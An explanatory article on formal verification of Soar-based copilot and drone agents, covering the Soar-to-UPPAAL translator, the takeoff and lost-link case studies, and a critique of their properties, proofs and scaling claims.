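# Siddhartha Bhattacharyya's formal verification of Soar agents

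## Soar agents, model checking and the problem Bhattacharyya set out to solve

Siddhartha Bhattacharyya is a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology (Florida Tech) who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that a system behaves as required. His faculty profile, Florida Tech's *Siddhartha Bhattacharyya*, lists him as associate professor and program chair for computer science and software engineering. Much of his research concerns software agents that work with a human in a cockpit or on a mission, such as a copilot program that monitors a takeoff while a human pilot flies. He and his collaborators write these agents in Soar, a cognitive architecture that provides a fixed framework of memories, decision procedure and learning, and represents an agent's knowledge as if-then rules. They then translate the rules into a model that a program called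 a model checker can search exhaustively for misbehavior.

Bhattacharyya's work goes back to a 2015 conference paper on trusted cognitive modeling, from his time as a senior research engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, an early poster by Florida Tech and Rockwell Collins, sets the ambitious goal of guaranteeing that the agent always follows US Federal Aviation Administration standards. The team took its requirements from pilot training standards and coded existing checklists as a graph in Soar. The agent would learn the best path through the graph by trial and reward, but would use the resulting rules in operation only after they had been formally verified.

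In the abstract, Bhattacharyya explained that this last step was necessary because the usual design methods help an agent adapt but cannot show that the adapted parts are correct or diagnose conflicts among the agent's rules. By 2018, he and his co-authors were writing more bluntly that systems built in cognitive architectures could not yet be used in safety-critical settings because the methods for assuring their correctness were inadequate.

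Bhattacharyya is still working on the problem, now with agents that use machine learning. In Florida Tech's May 2025 announcement of a NASA-funded project, *NASA Asks Researchers to Help Define Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems*, he asked, "How do we convey assumptions for trust, from design time to operation". According to the announcement, engineers trust a system that performs as designed, while operators trust one that does what they expect. A proof is most directly relevant to the engineers' kind of trust.

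### How a Soar agent decides

Soar dates from the early 1980s. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes Soar and ACT-R, which has closer ties to psychology and brain research, as the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Every Soar agent uses the same architecture, which can't solve anything until someone supplies rules, so building an agent for a new task means writing a new set of rules.

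The agent's working memory is its current picture of the situation: sensor readings, intermediate conclusions, goals, commands waiting to go out. It consists of small triples, each with an object, an attribute and a value (flight data, throttle, 0.85). A production rule has conditions, which Soar matches against these triples, and actions, which mostly add or remove triples. The following rule is a cut-down version of one in an air-taxi copilot by Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*:

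```
sp {propose*takeoff
   (state <s> ^flight-mode vertical
              ^io.input-link.flightdata.throttle < 0.9)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name takeoff)}
```

This rule proposes an operator, or candidate action, named takeoff if the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle reading is below 0.9. The letters `sp` stand for "Soar production", `<s>` and `<o>` are variables, a caret marks an attribute, and the arrow separates conditions from actions. The plus sign marks takeoff as an acceptable candidate, which is all the rule does. A separate "apply" rule makes the actual changes once Soar has selected takeoff, for example by placing a command in the output part of working memory.

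Between proposing and applying comes a decision. Soar runs through the same cycle over and over:

1. **Input.** New sensor data enters working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** All rules that match fire in parallel, wave after wave, until nothing new matches. They draw conclusions about the situation, propose operators and compare them. (The Soar manual has "proposal" as the name of this phase.)
3. **Decision.** A fixed procedure selects one operator.
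4. **Application.** The apply rules for that operator fire.
5. **Output.** Commands go to the outside world.

If the throttle passes 0.9, the rule above stops matching and Soar automatically withdraws the proposal, but anything an apply rule has written stays until something removes it. Variables in an ordinary program keep their last value instead of being withdrawn automatically, so anyone who uses them to model a Soar agent has to reproduce the withdrawal some other way or show that the agent never depends on it.

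Soar often has several operators to choose from, and rules rank them using preferences. A preference can mark one operator as better than another, or as best or worst overall, and a "prohibit" preference excludes an operator regardless of any other preferences. If the preferences make the remaining candidates equally good, Soar by default picks one at random.

Soar reaches an impasse when the preferences do not determine which operator to select, when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator. It then opens a substate, or subgoal, which is a separate workspace where the agent can reason about what is missing. For example, a robot with no rule for choosing between two doors might simulate going through each and compare where it would end up.

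Chunking turns the result of that reasoning into a new rule. Soar traces back through the substate, collects the facts in the original situation that the result depended on, and makes them the conditions of a rule whose action is the result. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires immediately and the impasse does not arise. According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that new rules are correct relative to the reasoning that produced them. This is a weaker guarantee than safety, because the reasoning itself may have been poor. An agent that learns this way can also end up acting on rules that no engineer has read.

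Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked at several rule-based systems for the cockpit, including ACT-R. Their stated reasons for choosing Soar are its several kinds of memory, its built-in learning, and its rules, which they describe as first-order logic and therefore open to verification. Soar agents also run on embedded hardware and in simulators, so a team can try out a design quickly. The explicit rules make a proof conceivable, but learning may change them afterwards, which makes it hard to say exactly what has been proved. The rules also do not specify all of an agent's behavior. The architecture's own code determines how Soar resolves preferences and when it withdraws a proposal, and no agent's rule file includes that code.

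### Model checking and the cost of size

A model checker needs a model, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a property, which is a precise statement of what should be true. The simplest kind starts from the initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches, recording the states until it finds no new ones. If the property holds, the checker has proved it for the model. If the property fails, the checker can produce a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the model that violates the property. Designers often find a counterexample more useful than a proof because it shows how the failure happens.

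A simulation covers one run at a time. Suppose an engine can fail at any of 400 moments during a takeoff, and the pilot can answer the copilot's warning at any of 50 moments afterwards. That makes 20,000 combinations, and a team that flies a few dozen of them in a simulator can't be certain about the rest. A model checker covers all of them, but it usually represents the aircraft with a few simplified equations, while the simulator models it in detail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the difficulty of scaling up tests as a reason to use formal methods, and they still fly their scenarios in a simulator.

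The number of states an exhaustive search may have to cover grows quickly as variables are added. A model with 10 yes/no variables has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and one with 30 has up to 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Adding one airspeed variable that takes whole values from 0 to 200 raises the maximum to about 216 billion. This growth is called state explosion. The raw count overstates the work, because not every combination is reachable and modern tools handle large sets of states together instead of one by one. Even so, state explosion is why verification teams simplify their models, and each simplification is worth checking.

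### Timed automata and UPPAAL's queries

The team considered NuSMV (another model checker), PVS (a theorem prover) and Z3 (a solver for logical formulas) for their first translator before choosing UPPAAL. They wanted a tool that could represent timing, which matters when software controls a physical machine, and display its counterexamples graphically. LEAP at Chapman illustrates the need for timing in its teaching notes with a railway gate. An untimed tool such as nuXmv, which the team adopted later for the air taxi, can establish that the gate closes after a train approaches, but checking whether it closes within five seconds requires clocks.

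UPPAAL's models are networks of timed automata. A timed automaton is a finite graph of locations and transitions, with clocks that hold real numbers and all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset clocks to zero, and it can have a guard, a condition that must be true for the automaton to take the transition. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must stay true while the automaton is there.

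A copilot that has to announce an engine failure might be modeled as an automaton with the locations Monitoring, Detected and Announced. The transition into Detected resets a clock *x*, and the invariant *x* ≤ 1 on Detected means that the automaton must leave that location within one second. Another automaton can represent the pilot and synchronize with the first, so that the copilot's announcement triggers the pilot's response. Clocks have infinitely many possible values, but the search stays finite because UPPAAL groups together clock values whose differences affect neither the guards and invariants nor the property being checked.

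Engineers state properties as queries. Four forms matter for Bhattacharyya's agents:

| Query | Plain reading | Example for a copilot |
|---|---|---|
| `A[] p` | *p* holds in every reachable state | The gear never retracts on the ground |
| `E<> p` | At least one run reaches a state where *p* holds | The agent is able to finish the checklist |
| `A<> p` | Every run reaches a state where *p* holds | The agent always finishes the checklist in the end |
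| `p --> q` | Whenever *p* holds, *q* holds then or later, however the run continues | A warning follows every engine failure |

A copilot that finishes its checklist on one run and hangs on all the others satisfies the `E<>` query but fails the `A<>` query.

UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines the leads-to form, `p --> q`, as `A[] (p imply A<> q)`, so the query holds trivially if *p* never occurs. A proof that a warning follows every engine failure is therefore worthless if the engine in the model cannot fail. The form also sets no deadline, so a warning an hour late would satisfy it. An engineer who wants the warning within two seconds has to add a clock to the model and the query.

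### Why the rules need a translation

Some agent languages have their own model checkers, such as GWENDOLEN, a language for agents that reason with beliefs, desires and intentions. GWENDOLEN's checker works directly on the program that the agent will run, which *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* highlights as an advantage. Soar has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each construct does, so a checker has no basis for analysing a Soar program. Bhattacharyya's solution is a translator that converts Soar rules into the input language of an existing model checker.

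*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a similar project by other researchers, who translated a Soar model of air-traffic contingency procedures into a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete steps with continuous change. According to the survey, cognitive models can reproduce the underlying reasons for human error, while simpler models need a researcher to add the errors by hand, but the complexity of cognitive models makes them harder to verify.

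The translation is difficult because Soar and UPPAAL represent data differently. Soar's working memory is a graph that grows and shrinks as the agent runs, and its variables get values only when a rule matches. Soar doesn't require programmers to declare which attributes exist or what values they may take, whereas UPPAAL needs its variables declared in advance, with bounded ranges for the discrete ones. The early poster, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, lists run-time bindings and pointers as open difficulties.

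If a translator produces a model that allows behavior the real agent never shows, the checker may report counterexamples that could not happen, which wastes some of an engineer's time. Leaving out behavior that the agent does show is more serious, because the checker may then prove a property that the agent violates in flight, and the output would not reveal the mistake. In 2018 the team aimed for the translated model to behave like the Soar agent at least with respect to the properties being verified. That goal is sensible and much easier to meet than full equivalence, but the checker cannot confirm that a translation meets it, because the checker works only on the translated model.

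## An airliner copilot for engine failure at takeoff

*Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, 2018) presented an initial version of the team's translator from Soar to UPPAAL and tried it on a copilot for airliner takeoffs. The team had already used the approach on a drone that chose its direction in enclosed areas. In the takeoff example, the agent worked with a human.

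In an airliner cockpit, the "pilot flying" handles the primary controls, while the "pilot not flying" monitors the instruments, makes callouts and carries out secondary tasks. The Soar agent acts as the pilot not flying. The human pilot remains responsible for the flight's safety.

Before takeoff the crew works out a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length and condition of the runway, the flap setting and the engine thrust. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can start to brake and still stop within the available distance. If an engine fails above V1, the crew continues the takeoff and deals with the failure in the air, because braking would probably take the aircraft off the end of the runway. If an engine fails between 80 knots and V1, the crew abandons the takeoff and stops, which is called a rejected takeoff.

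The team took the normal takeoff procedure and the engine-failure procedure from a Boeing 737 operating handbook. In a normal takeoff, the callouts include "airspeed alive" at 80 knots and "rotate" when it is time to raise the nose. Each callout also prompts the next task, so an automated copilot has to make the same callouts at the same points for the human to follow what is happening. The team encoded the two procedures in 15 Soar rules.

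### From rules to automata

The translator uses ANTLR (Another Tool for Language Recognition), a program that builds a parser from a grammar, in this case one for Soar rules. The parser breaks the rule file into tokens, separates each rule's conditions from its actions, and produces a syntax tree. The translator then extracts the variables from the tree and writes an UPPAAL model as an XML file.

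UPPAAL needs a fixed list of variables, so the translator follows each path through Soar's graph to a useful value and joins the names along the way with underscores. The airspeed reading, which a Soar rule would reach through `^io.input-link.flightdata.airspeed`, becomes `state_io_input_link_flightdata_airspeed`. UPPAAL also allows text only as constants, and its exhaustive search ignores floating-point numbers, so a symbol such as `initialize` needs a numeric code and airspeed has to be a whole number.

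Each rule then becomes one timed automaton. In the paper's notation, a rule is a triple *rname*(*V*, *Pre*(Φ), *Post*(Ψ)), where *V* is the set of variables, Φ = {φ₁, …, φₘ} the conditions and Ψ = {ψ₁, …, ψᵣ} the actions. The automaton has two locations, Start and Run. The transition from Start to Run has the guard φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₘ, so all the conditions must hold, and it performs all the actions as variable updates. A transition back from Run to Start, with no guard or updates, makes the rule available again.

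A Soar rule always fires when its conditions match, but a UPPAAL automaton can wait forever in a location that has no invariant, and these locations have none. The team therefore added a scheduler, another automaton that makes the others move. In its Check location, the scheduler tests whether the agent has reached its goal. If not, it moves to its Run location and broadcasts a signal, `Run_Rule`, to all the rule automata. Every automaton whose guard is true must then fire, and the scheduler returns to Check.

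The paper's worked example is `proposeInitialize`, the rule that starts the agent. In Soar's syntax it amounts to this:

```
sp {proposeInitialize
   (state <s> ^superstate nil
             -^name)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <o> +)
   (<o> ^name initialize)}
```

The minus sign means that the state must not have a name yet. Soar gives the top-level state a `superstate` attribute with the value `nil`, since there is no state above it, so both conditions hold when the agent has just started. The corresponding automaton is:

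```
Start -> Run   on Run_Rule
   guard:   state_name == nil and state_superstate == nil
   update:  state_operator_name = initialize

Run -> Start   on Run_Rule
   no guard, no update
```

The model then runs as follows:

1. All the rule automata are in Start, and the guard of `proposeInitialize` is the only one that is true.
2. The scheduler finds that the agent has not reached its goal and broadcasts `Run_Rule`. The automaton for `proposeInitialize` moves to Run and sets the operator name to `initialize`.
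3. On the next broadcast, `proposeInitialize` returns to Start. The apply rule for `initialize` can fire on the same broadcast, because its guard tests for that operator name. Such a rule normally gives the state a name, which stops `proposeInitialize` from firing again.

The model in this example is also simpler than Soar. Its propose rule writes directly to the variable that the apply rule reads, so proposing an operator also selects it. In Soar, a separate decision procedure selects the operator. If two propose rules fired on the same broadcast, Soar would compare their preferences, but in the model one would overwrite the other's operator name. UPPAAL evaluates queries only after a transition is complete, so no query could detect the overwritten proposal.

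Soar also withdraws a proposal when its conditions stop holding. In the model, the transition back to Start leaves the operator name unchanged, so the proposal remains until another rule replaces it. Neither simplification does harm if the rules propose one operator at a time and each new proposal replaces the last. This is plausible for a checklist with a fixed order, but it is an assumption about the agent, and a designer who adds a rule could break it without noticing.

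The 2018 paper states without proof that the algorithm guarantees that each automaton's runs contain every behavior that firing the corresponding rule can produce. The group published a proof in 2021 with its work on drones. The guarantee applies to individual rules, but the differences in selection and withdrawal come from the Soar architecture that runs them.

### The copilot in the simulator

The team also connected the agent to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. A small linking program read the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and position and put them into Soar's working memory every 200 milliseconds. The agent executed each rule within 100 milliseconds, so a propose rule and its apply rule could both run before the next reading arrived. After some experiments, the team set the simulated velocity to change every 150 milliseconds at maximum acceleration, which gave the agent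 a nearly continuous rise in speed.

To speak, the agent added text to a `speech` node in the output part of working memory, and a text-to-speech program read it aloud. The translator also covered these rules, representing each spoken command as an update to a variable. The team flew multiple scenarios, injecting engine faults at various times, to check that the copilot's design made sense in use.

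### Four properties and their formulas

UPPAAL could not use X-Plane as its source of flight data. The team wrote an input template, a part of the formal model that stands in for the aircraft and its sensors, and had it update the airspeed at every step using a first-order model of the aircraft's velocity, which they planned to refine. They made two versions of the whole model, one for a normal takeoff and one for a takeoff with an engine failure, and published four of the properties they checked:

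| | Requirement in words | UPPAAL query |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An airspeed above 80 is followed by the "airspeed alive" rule | `state_io_input_link_flightdata_airspeed == 80 --> state_operator_name == callaa` |
| R2 | Every run leads to the "airspeed alive" callout | `A<> state_operator_name == callaa` |
| R3 | Every run leads to the "rotate" callout | `A<> state_operator_name == callrotate` |
| R4 | The copilot abandons the takeoff if an engine is out and the speed is below the threshold | `state_abandon == true --> applycallAbandon_0.Run` |

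The formulas are what UPPAAL checks, and two of them differ from the wording in ways that matter.

The wording of R1 is "greater than 80", but the formula tests whether the airspeed is exactly 80. Suppose the airspeed in the model rose by 3 knots at each step. It would go from 78 to 81 without ever equaling 80, and R1 would hold even if the copilot stayed silent for the whole takeoff. Replacing `==` with `>` would not fix this. The airspeed is still above 80 when the aircraft reaches 120 knots, and a leads-to query would then demand another callout, because the earlier one does not count. A better formula would use a flag that becomes true when the copilot makes the callout and stays true afterwards:

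```
airspeed > 80 --> callout_made == true
```

This version works however the airspeed rises, and a single callout satisfies it.

R1 also refers to applying the rule, but its formula depends only on the operator's name. Propose rules set that name in the translated model, so a proposal is enough to satisfy R1, R2 or R3, whether or not the copilot then speaks. The formula for R4 is stricter because `applycallAbandon_0.Run` is true only when the automaton for the apply rule is in its Run location, which means that the rule has fired.

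R4 has a different gap, because its wording describes an engine failure at low speed but its formula applies only once a flag called `state_abandon` is set. The copilot must first notice the failure, compare the speed with the threshold and set the flag. If an error in the rules kept the flag from ever being set, R4 would hold trivially. If an error set the flag above V1, R4 would still hold as long as the copilot then abandoned the takeoff, although doing so could put the aircraft off the end of the runway. Two queries that are not among the four would close the gap, one checking that an engine failure between 80 knots and V1 sets the flag and one checking that a failure above V1 never does.

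The proofs also omit timing, although it was one of the team's main reasons for choosing UPPAAL. Each rule automaton has a clock, but the algorithm never resets it and none of the four queries uses a clock, so R4 sets no deadline for responding to the abandon flag. The published proofs do not depend on the 100-millisecond figure for executing a rule, which comes from the simulator setup.

### The counter that could grow without limit

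When the team checked R1, R2 and R3 on the normal takeoff, UPPAAL stopped with an out-of-range error. A counter that the team had added to the agent to deal with waiting caused the error.

A copilot has nothing to do for much of a takeoff. While the aircraft accelerates towards 80 knots, for example, no callout is due, so no rule would normally propose an operator. Soar would treat this as an impasse and open a subgoal, which the designers considered unnecessary for such a simple procedure. They instead had the agent count until new flight data required it to act, a technique programmers call a busy-wait. Each count changes working memory, which Soar treats as progress.

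The rules set no limit on the count. This never caused trouble in the simulator, because some event always occurred before the number grew too large. UPPAAL integers range from −32,768 to 32,767 by default, and assigning a value outside that range aborts the verification. If the agent started at zero and counted once every 100 milliseconds, it would pass the upper limit after about 55 minutes. A takeoff roll lasts about a minute at most, so testers could fly thousands of realistic takeoffs without seeing the problem. An exhaustive search also covers runs in which the agent keeps waiting.

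Bhattacharyya and colleagues concluded that the copilot could, in some respects, time out during a period without events. The error is good evidence that the counter had no bound, which is a defect in the design. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in an aircraft, because 32,767 is the limit of UPPAAL's default integers, and the agent's own software may allow far larger numbers. The defect came from the workaround, not the takeoff procedure. According to the Soar manual, an impasse does not necessarily indicate a problem, and new input can end one by allowing the agent to select an operator. The agent might therefore have been able to wait in a subgoal.

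A simpler repair would be a flag that flips between 0 and 1. It would change working memory on every cycle, as the counter does, but could never overflow. The model would also be much easier to search, since a flag has two values and the counter can have more than 32,000.

An aborted run neither proves nor refutes a property. The team's outline of their paper mentions changes made to the agent as a result of verification, but they describe no repair to the counter and no second run of R1 to R3. They do report proving R4 on the engine-failure model, which they take to show that the copilot responds appropriately to the abandon event. Under the formula, the proof means that once the abandon flag is set, the rule for abandoning the takeoff eventually fires.

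### Limits of the first translator

The authors call their method a proof of concept, and the translator handled only part of the Soar language. It could translate conditions that combine several tests with "and" or "or", and actions that add elements to working memory. It supported two of the twelve preference types the authors count (the current Soar manual describes eleven). An agent that uses "prohibit" to rule out a dangerous action, and "better" and "worst" to rank the rest, would need more than two types.

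The translator did not support arithmetic in a rule's actions, so it is unclear how the counter, which adds one to a number, got into the UPPAAL model. The translator also did not support attributes with several values. Soar's working memory can record two active warnings under the same attribute, but a flattened UPPAAL variable holds only one value, so the second warning would overwrite the first. The example did not include subgoals.

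Even supported features can be hard to translate correctly. The 2018 paper listed "or" conditions among the features its translator could handle. *Merge SummerMueller's TCAVL improvements* (GitHub, August 2025) lists corrections to how TCAVL, a public Soar-to-UPPAAL translator, expands variables when a rule contains several such conditions.

The scenario was deterministic. The model left out sensor error and human reaction time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted to add both using probabilities, and they later built a probabilistic translator. The published model also has no automaton for the human pilot, so the proof of R4 covers the copilot's rules but not its cooperation with the pilot. The group returned to human-machine teams in its 2021 air-taxi study, using a second translator that produces models for nuXmv.

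Learning was the largest omission, given the project's aim of verifying what an agent learns. The authors cited learning as Soar's advantage over PLEXIL, a NASA plan-execution language that already had a formal semantics and machine-checked proofs of properties such as determinism. But the 15 copilot rules came from a handbook and stayed fixed. The authors left learned rule changes for future work, explaining that they are hard to translate because they are implicit in Soar.

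Learning would also make the model larger, because every new rule adds an automaton. Fifteen automata with two locations each allow up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of locations, before counting variables or clocks, and each further rule doubles that maximum. UPPAAL can handle models of this size, but an agent with hundreds of rules would be harder to verify. The authors planned to try merging several rules into a single automaton.

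## A drone that loses its radio link and learns new rules

The airliner copilot's 15 rules never changed, so the agent always ran the rules that the team had translated. A proof covers only the translated rules, so an agent that learns a new rule during a flight is then running a program that nobody has checked. A single new rule can greatly change what the agent does, even if the older rules stay the same. For example, it could add a preference that reverses the order of two operators.

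An early poster by Florida Tech and Rockwell Collins, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, deals with this by separating learning from operation. An offline agent learns to work through the checklist by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and the online agent receives the resulting rules only after engineers have verified them. The poster is undated, but Bhattacharyya's affiliation with Florida Tech and Rockwell Collins's status as a separate company suggest a date between 2015 and 2018.

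The properties for this check cover the whole checklist: the agent must start within a certain number of execution steps, check every item, and finish within a given range of steps. The loop keeps the proof consistent with the running program, but the online agent cannot use anything it learns until the team has translated and checked the rules again. This limitation is minor when the agent learns a checklist on the ground, but more serious when a drone has lost contact with its operators.

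### The lost-link procedure

A pilot on the ground flies a large drone over a radio link. If the link fails, the drone has to act alone, and an unexpected change of course or altitude adds to air traffic controllers' workload and reduces safety. In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation* (2021), Natasha Neogi and Jon Holbrook of NASA's Langley Research Center and their colleagues, including Bhattacharyya, built a Soar agent for this situation. Its contingency procedures draw on documents, including a flight manual for the MQ-9 military drone, and on interviews with drone pilots.

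| | Situation | Timer | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Baseline | None | Makes no change |
| C2 | Link lost over a populated to lightly populated area | 1 minute | Returns to base if the link is still down when the timer expires |
| C3 | Link lost over a lightly populated area | 8 minutes | Returns to base if the link is still down when the timer expires |
| C4 | Link lost over an unpopulated area | 1 minute | Descends to try to regain the link, keeps its course, then climbs back and continues |

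The overriding safety constraint is that the drone must not fly over a populated area without a link for more than one minute. C2 and C3 overlap over lightly populated areas, where the drone could wait one minute or eight. A longer wait gives the link more time to return and the mission a better chance of continuing, but also gives the drone more time to reach a town. Neogi and colleagues saw this overlap as an opportunity for the agent to learn.

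### How two contingencies tie

When the link fails over a lightly populated area, the conditions for both C2 and C3 hold and Soar has two proposals. According to the Soar manual, a state can have only one operator at a time, so the decision procedure has to choose. It applies a fixed series of tests:

1. Does either operator have a "require" preference? Neither does.
2. Which operators are acceptable? Both are.
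3. Does a "prohibit" or "reject" preference remove one? No.
4. Is one of them worse than the other? No preference compares them.
5. Does one have a "best" preference, which would eliminate the other? No.
6. Does one have a "worst" preference, which would eliminate it? No.
7. Do "indifferent" preferences make the two interchangeable, so that Soar may pick either? No.

Soar has run out of tests with two candidates left, so it reaches a tie impasse. The other impasse types arise when preferences contradict each other (A is better than B and B is better than A), when they impose impossible constraints (two operators are both required), or when the decision produces no new operator. A tie is a good occasion for learning because a single extra preference can end it, whereas no extra preference can end an impasse over impossible constraints.

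Neogi and colleagues write this procedure out as pseudocode, but the printed version mishandles the drone's situation. Read literally, it stops at the first test if no operator is required. Its last test reports a tie only if one remaining candidate is indifferent and another is not. C2 and C3 have no indifference preferences, so the pseudocode would choose between them at random. The paper's text describes ties correctly, and the error does not affect Soar's own code, but a translator that followed the pseudocode literally would miss the impasse that the example depends on.

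### What the drone learned

Soar responds to the tie by opening a substate, and chunking turns whatever resolves the tie into a new rule. The team guided this process with strategies taken from human crews. They examined 29 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about arrivals at Charlotte Douglas airport, found 99 statements describing pilots or controllers coping well with a disturbance, and sorted these into 19 strategies.

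Several strategies then became Soar rules. For example, "Adjust or deviate from current plan based on risk assessment" became a rule that cuts the eight-minute timer to two minutes if the drone is about to fly from a lightly populated area into a populated one. Another rule records the agent's decision each time it turns back, so that other drones can learn from it. Such sharing could improve a whole fleet, but one drone's experience would then change the behavior of other drones that engineers have already verified.

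Over a series of flight trials, the agent compared timers of different lengths, such as one, two, four and eight minutes. Neogi and colleagues report that it learned to create additional timers of two and four minutes and to prefer shorter timers to longer ones. They print the same learned rule as the illustration of both results. In simplified form, with plainer names, it reads:

```
sp {prefer-shorter-timer
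   :chunk
   (state <s> ^operator <long> +
              ^operator <short> +)
   (<long> ^timerLength 4)
   (<short> ^timerLength 2)
-->
   (<s> ^operator <short> > <long>)}
```

The conditions match when one acceptable operator has a four-minute timer and another has a two-minute timer. The action uses the `>` sign to mark the two-minute operator as better.

This is good evidence for the learned preference but not for the creation of new timers, because the rule can fire only once operators with both timers exist. Elsewhere in the paper, the rule that proposes a two-minute timer lacks the `:chunk` label of a learned rule, so the designers probably wrote it. The printed chunk also does not resolve the original overlap, which was between one minute and eight. The agent would need similar rules for other pairs of timers, and the authors imply that it learned some.

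Neogi and colleagues interpret the preference for the shorter timer as a learned inclination to check the ground below. The agent could not reliably predict when it would reach a populated area, and a shorter timer made it check more often. That may well describe the effect, but the rule itself tests only the lengths of the timers. Since chunking builds a rule's conditions from the facts that the result depended on, the reasoning in the substate apparently compared timer lengths without using the population or the state of the link. The preference therefore applies whenever the agent chooses between these two timers, including in places where a longer wait would be harmless. Neogi and colleagues conclude that the agent became more resilient, but they don't compare its missions with and without the learned rules.

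### Six requirements

The team translated the agent into UPPAAL and verified these requirements:

1. If the drone loses the link, the agent starts a timer until the link returns.
2. If it loses the link over a lightly populated or populated area, the agent starts C2.
3. If it loses the link over a lightly populated area, the agent starts C3.
4. If the agent has taken over control and the population is null, it starts C4.
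5. If the agent has taken over control and has to turn around (for example, because a one-minute timer has expired over a populated area), it commands the drone to reverse its path.
6. Learned rules resolve impasses that operator ties cause. This has two parts: (6a) a tie occurs, and (6b) the agent resolves ties by selecting the best learned solution.

Requirements 2 and 3 appear to contradict each other, because over a lightly populated area one requires C2 and the other C3. Neogi and colleagues give the requirements in words and refer to a companion article for the formulas, which determine whether both can hold. Both can hold as `E<>` queries, because UPPAAL only needs to find one run in which the drone starts C2 and another in which it starts C3. As leads-to queries, they would require the drone to start both contingencies on every run, one after the other. This could happen, because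 one of the agent's rules picks a new contingency when time runs out on the current one. But if the link came back after 30 seconds, the drone would not need to start the second contingency, and one of the two queries would fail.

Learning complicates the matter further. An agent that always prefers the shorter timer will choose C2 whenever C3 is also available. If requirement 3 means that the agent always starts C3, it could be true before learning and false afterwards. A requirement that survives learning would have to allow for the choice, for example:

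```
link_lost and lightly_populated --> C2_started or C3_started or not link_lost
```

The one-minute limit over populated areas is the constraint that is supposed to keep learning safe, and it is not among the six. Requirement 5 comes closest, but it applies only once the agent has recognized that it must turn around. A direct version would use a clock *x*, in seconds, that starts when the drone is over a populated area without a link:

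```
A[] (link_lost and over_populated_area and not turned_back) imply x <= 60
```

The condition `not turned_back` is needed because a drone that flies into a town for one minute takes about another minute to fly out. Without the condition, C2 itself could violate the limit. The plain-English constraint doesn't settle this, so the designer who writes the formula has to decide.

Requirement 6a is useful because it rules out a model in which no tie can occur, where 6b would hold without any learned rule doing anything. The word "resolve" needs care because, in Soar, a chunk that ranks two operators prevents the tie from arising again. A model that contains both the tie and the chunk must therefore either represent the moment before learning or count two competing proposals as a tie. "Best learned solution" also needs a definition, since the shortest timer is the safest choice but may be a poor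 one for the mission.

### What the translation proof covers

The companion article, *Assuring Intelligent Systems* (2021), by Neogi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, uses the same lost-link example over an urban area and adds a proof that the translation from Soar rules to timed automata is correct. The proof is meant to let engineers check both safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens) in UPPAAL and apply the results to the Soar rules.

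This is a real advance on testing a translator on examples. How much it establishes depends on how the authors describe Soar mathematically, because Soar has no official formal semantics. If their description of the decision procedure contained a mistake like the one in the pseudocode, the translation could be faithful to the description and still differ from the software. A claim about every run also requires a model that includes everything the agent can do, while a claim that something is possible, such as 6a, requires a model that excludes ties the real agent could never reach.

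*Assuring Intelligent Systems* also describes the approach as "agnostic to the learning mechanism" that produced the rules. This is convincing for chunking, because a chunk has the same syntax as a handwritten rule and a translator doesn't need to know where a rule came from. The claim is harder to extend to reinforcement learning, which can leave the text of the rules unchanged while adjusting numbers that influence which operator Soar selects. A translator that ignored those numbers would produce the same model before and after training, even though the agent's behavior had changed.

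Even for chunks, a proof that does not depend on the learning mechanism can become outdated when the drone learns a new rule. Neogi and colleagues say they use breadth-first search to expand the model's runs to include potential learning behavior, which suggests that they want to cover future rules as well as present ones. They give few details, and it is hard to see how the search could include a rule that nobody has anticipated. It is safer to assume that the proof covers only the learned rules already in the model. If the drone forms another chunk, the team has to translate and verify again, as in the poster's loop.

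### Twenty-one seconds on a laptop

UPPAAL took 1.21 seconds on average to verify requirement 6a and 20.85 seconds to verify 6b. The slowest of 100 runs took 1.33 seconds for 6a and 23.97 seconds for 6b. Neogi and colleagues used a MacBook Pro with 16 gigabytes of memory, and they write that the results show that the approach scales.

The times are short enough for a designer to recheck the agent after every change, but they do not show that the method scales. All 100 runs repeat the same check on the same agent in the same scenario, so the spread mostly reflects what else the laptop was doing. To measure scaling, the team would have to build a series of larger models, with more rules, timers or drones, and record how the time grows. They report neither the number of rules nor the number of states, so a later team could not use this result as a baseline. 6b took about 17 times as long as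 6a, which is the only comparison available. A likely reason is that UPPAAL can stop as soon as it finds one tie, but has to search everything to prove a claim about all ties.

Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019), in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, ran the kind of experiment that is missing here. They modeled agents written in ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, as timed automata and checked them in UPPAAL. Their test agent adds two numbers by counting up, using stored facts such as "4 comes after 3". They made it larger in three ways:

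| What grew | From | To | Time | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts, with the sum unchanged | 25 | 1,000 | 0.09 s to 2.7 s | 165 throughout |
| Stored facts, with a longer count to match | 25 | 1,000 | 0.1 s to 254.8 s | 681 to 29,931 |
| Rules, with a longer count to match | 100 | 1,000 | 0.8 s to 11.9 s | 11,806 to 17,230 |

Doubling both the facts and the count from 500 to 1,000 roughly quadrupled the time. That growth is manageable, and much slower than the doubling with each added variable that state explosion can cause. Langenfeld and colleagues also checked a published model of human spatial reasoning with about 40 rules, and UPPAAL took 146 milliseconds to show that the model never gets stuck.

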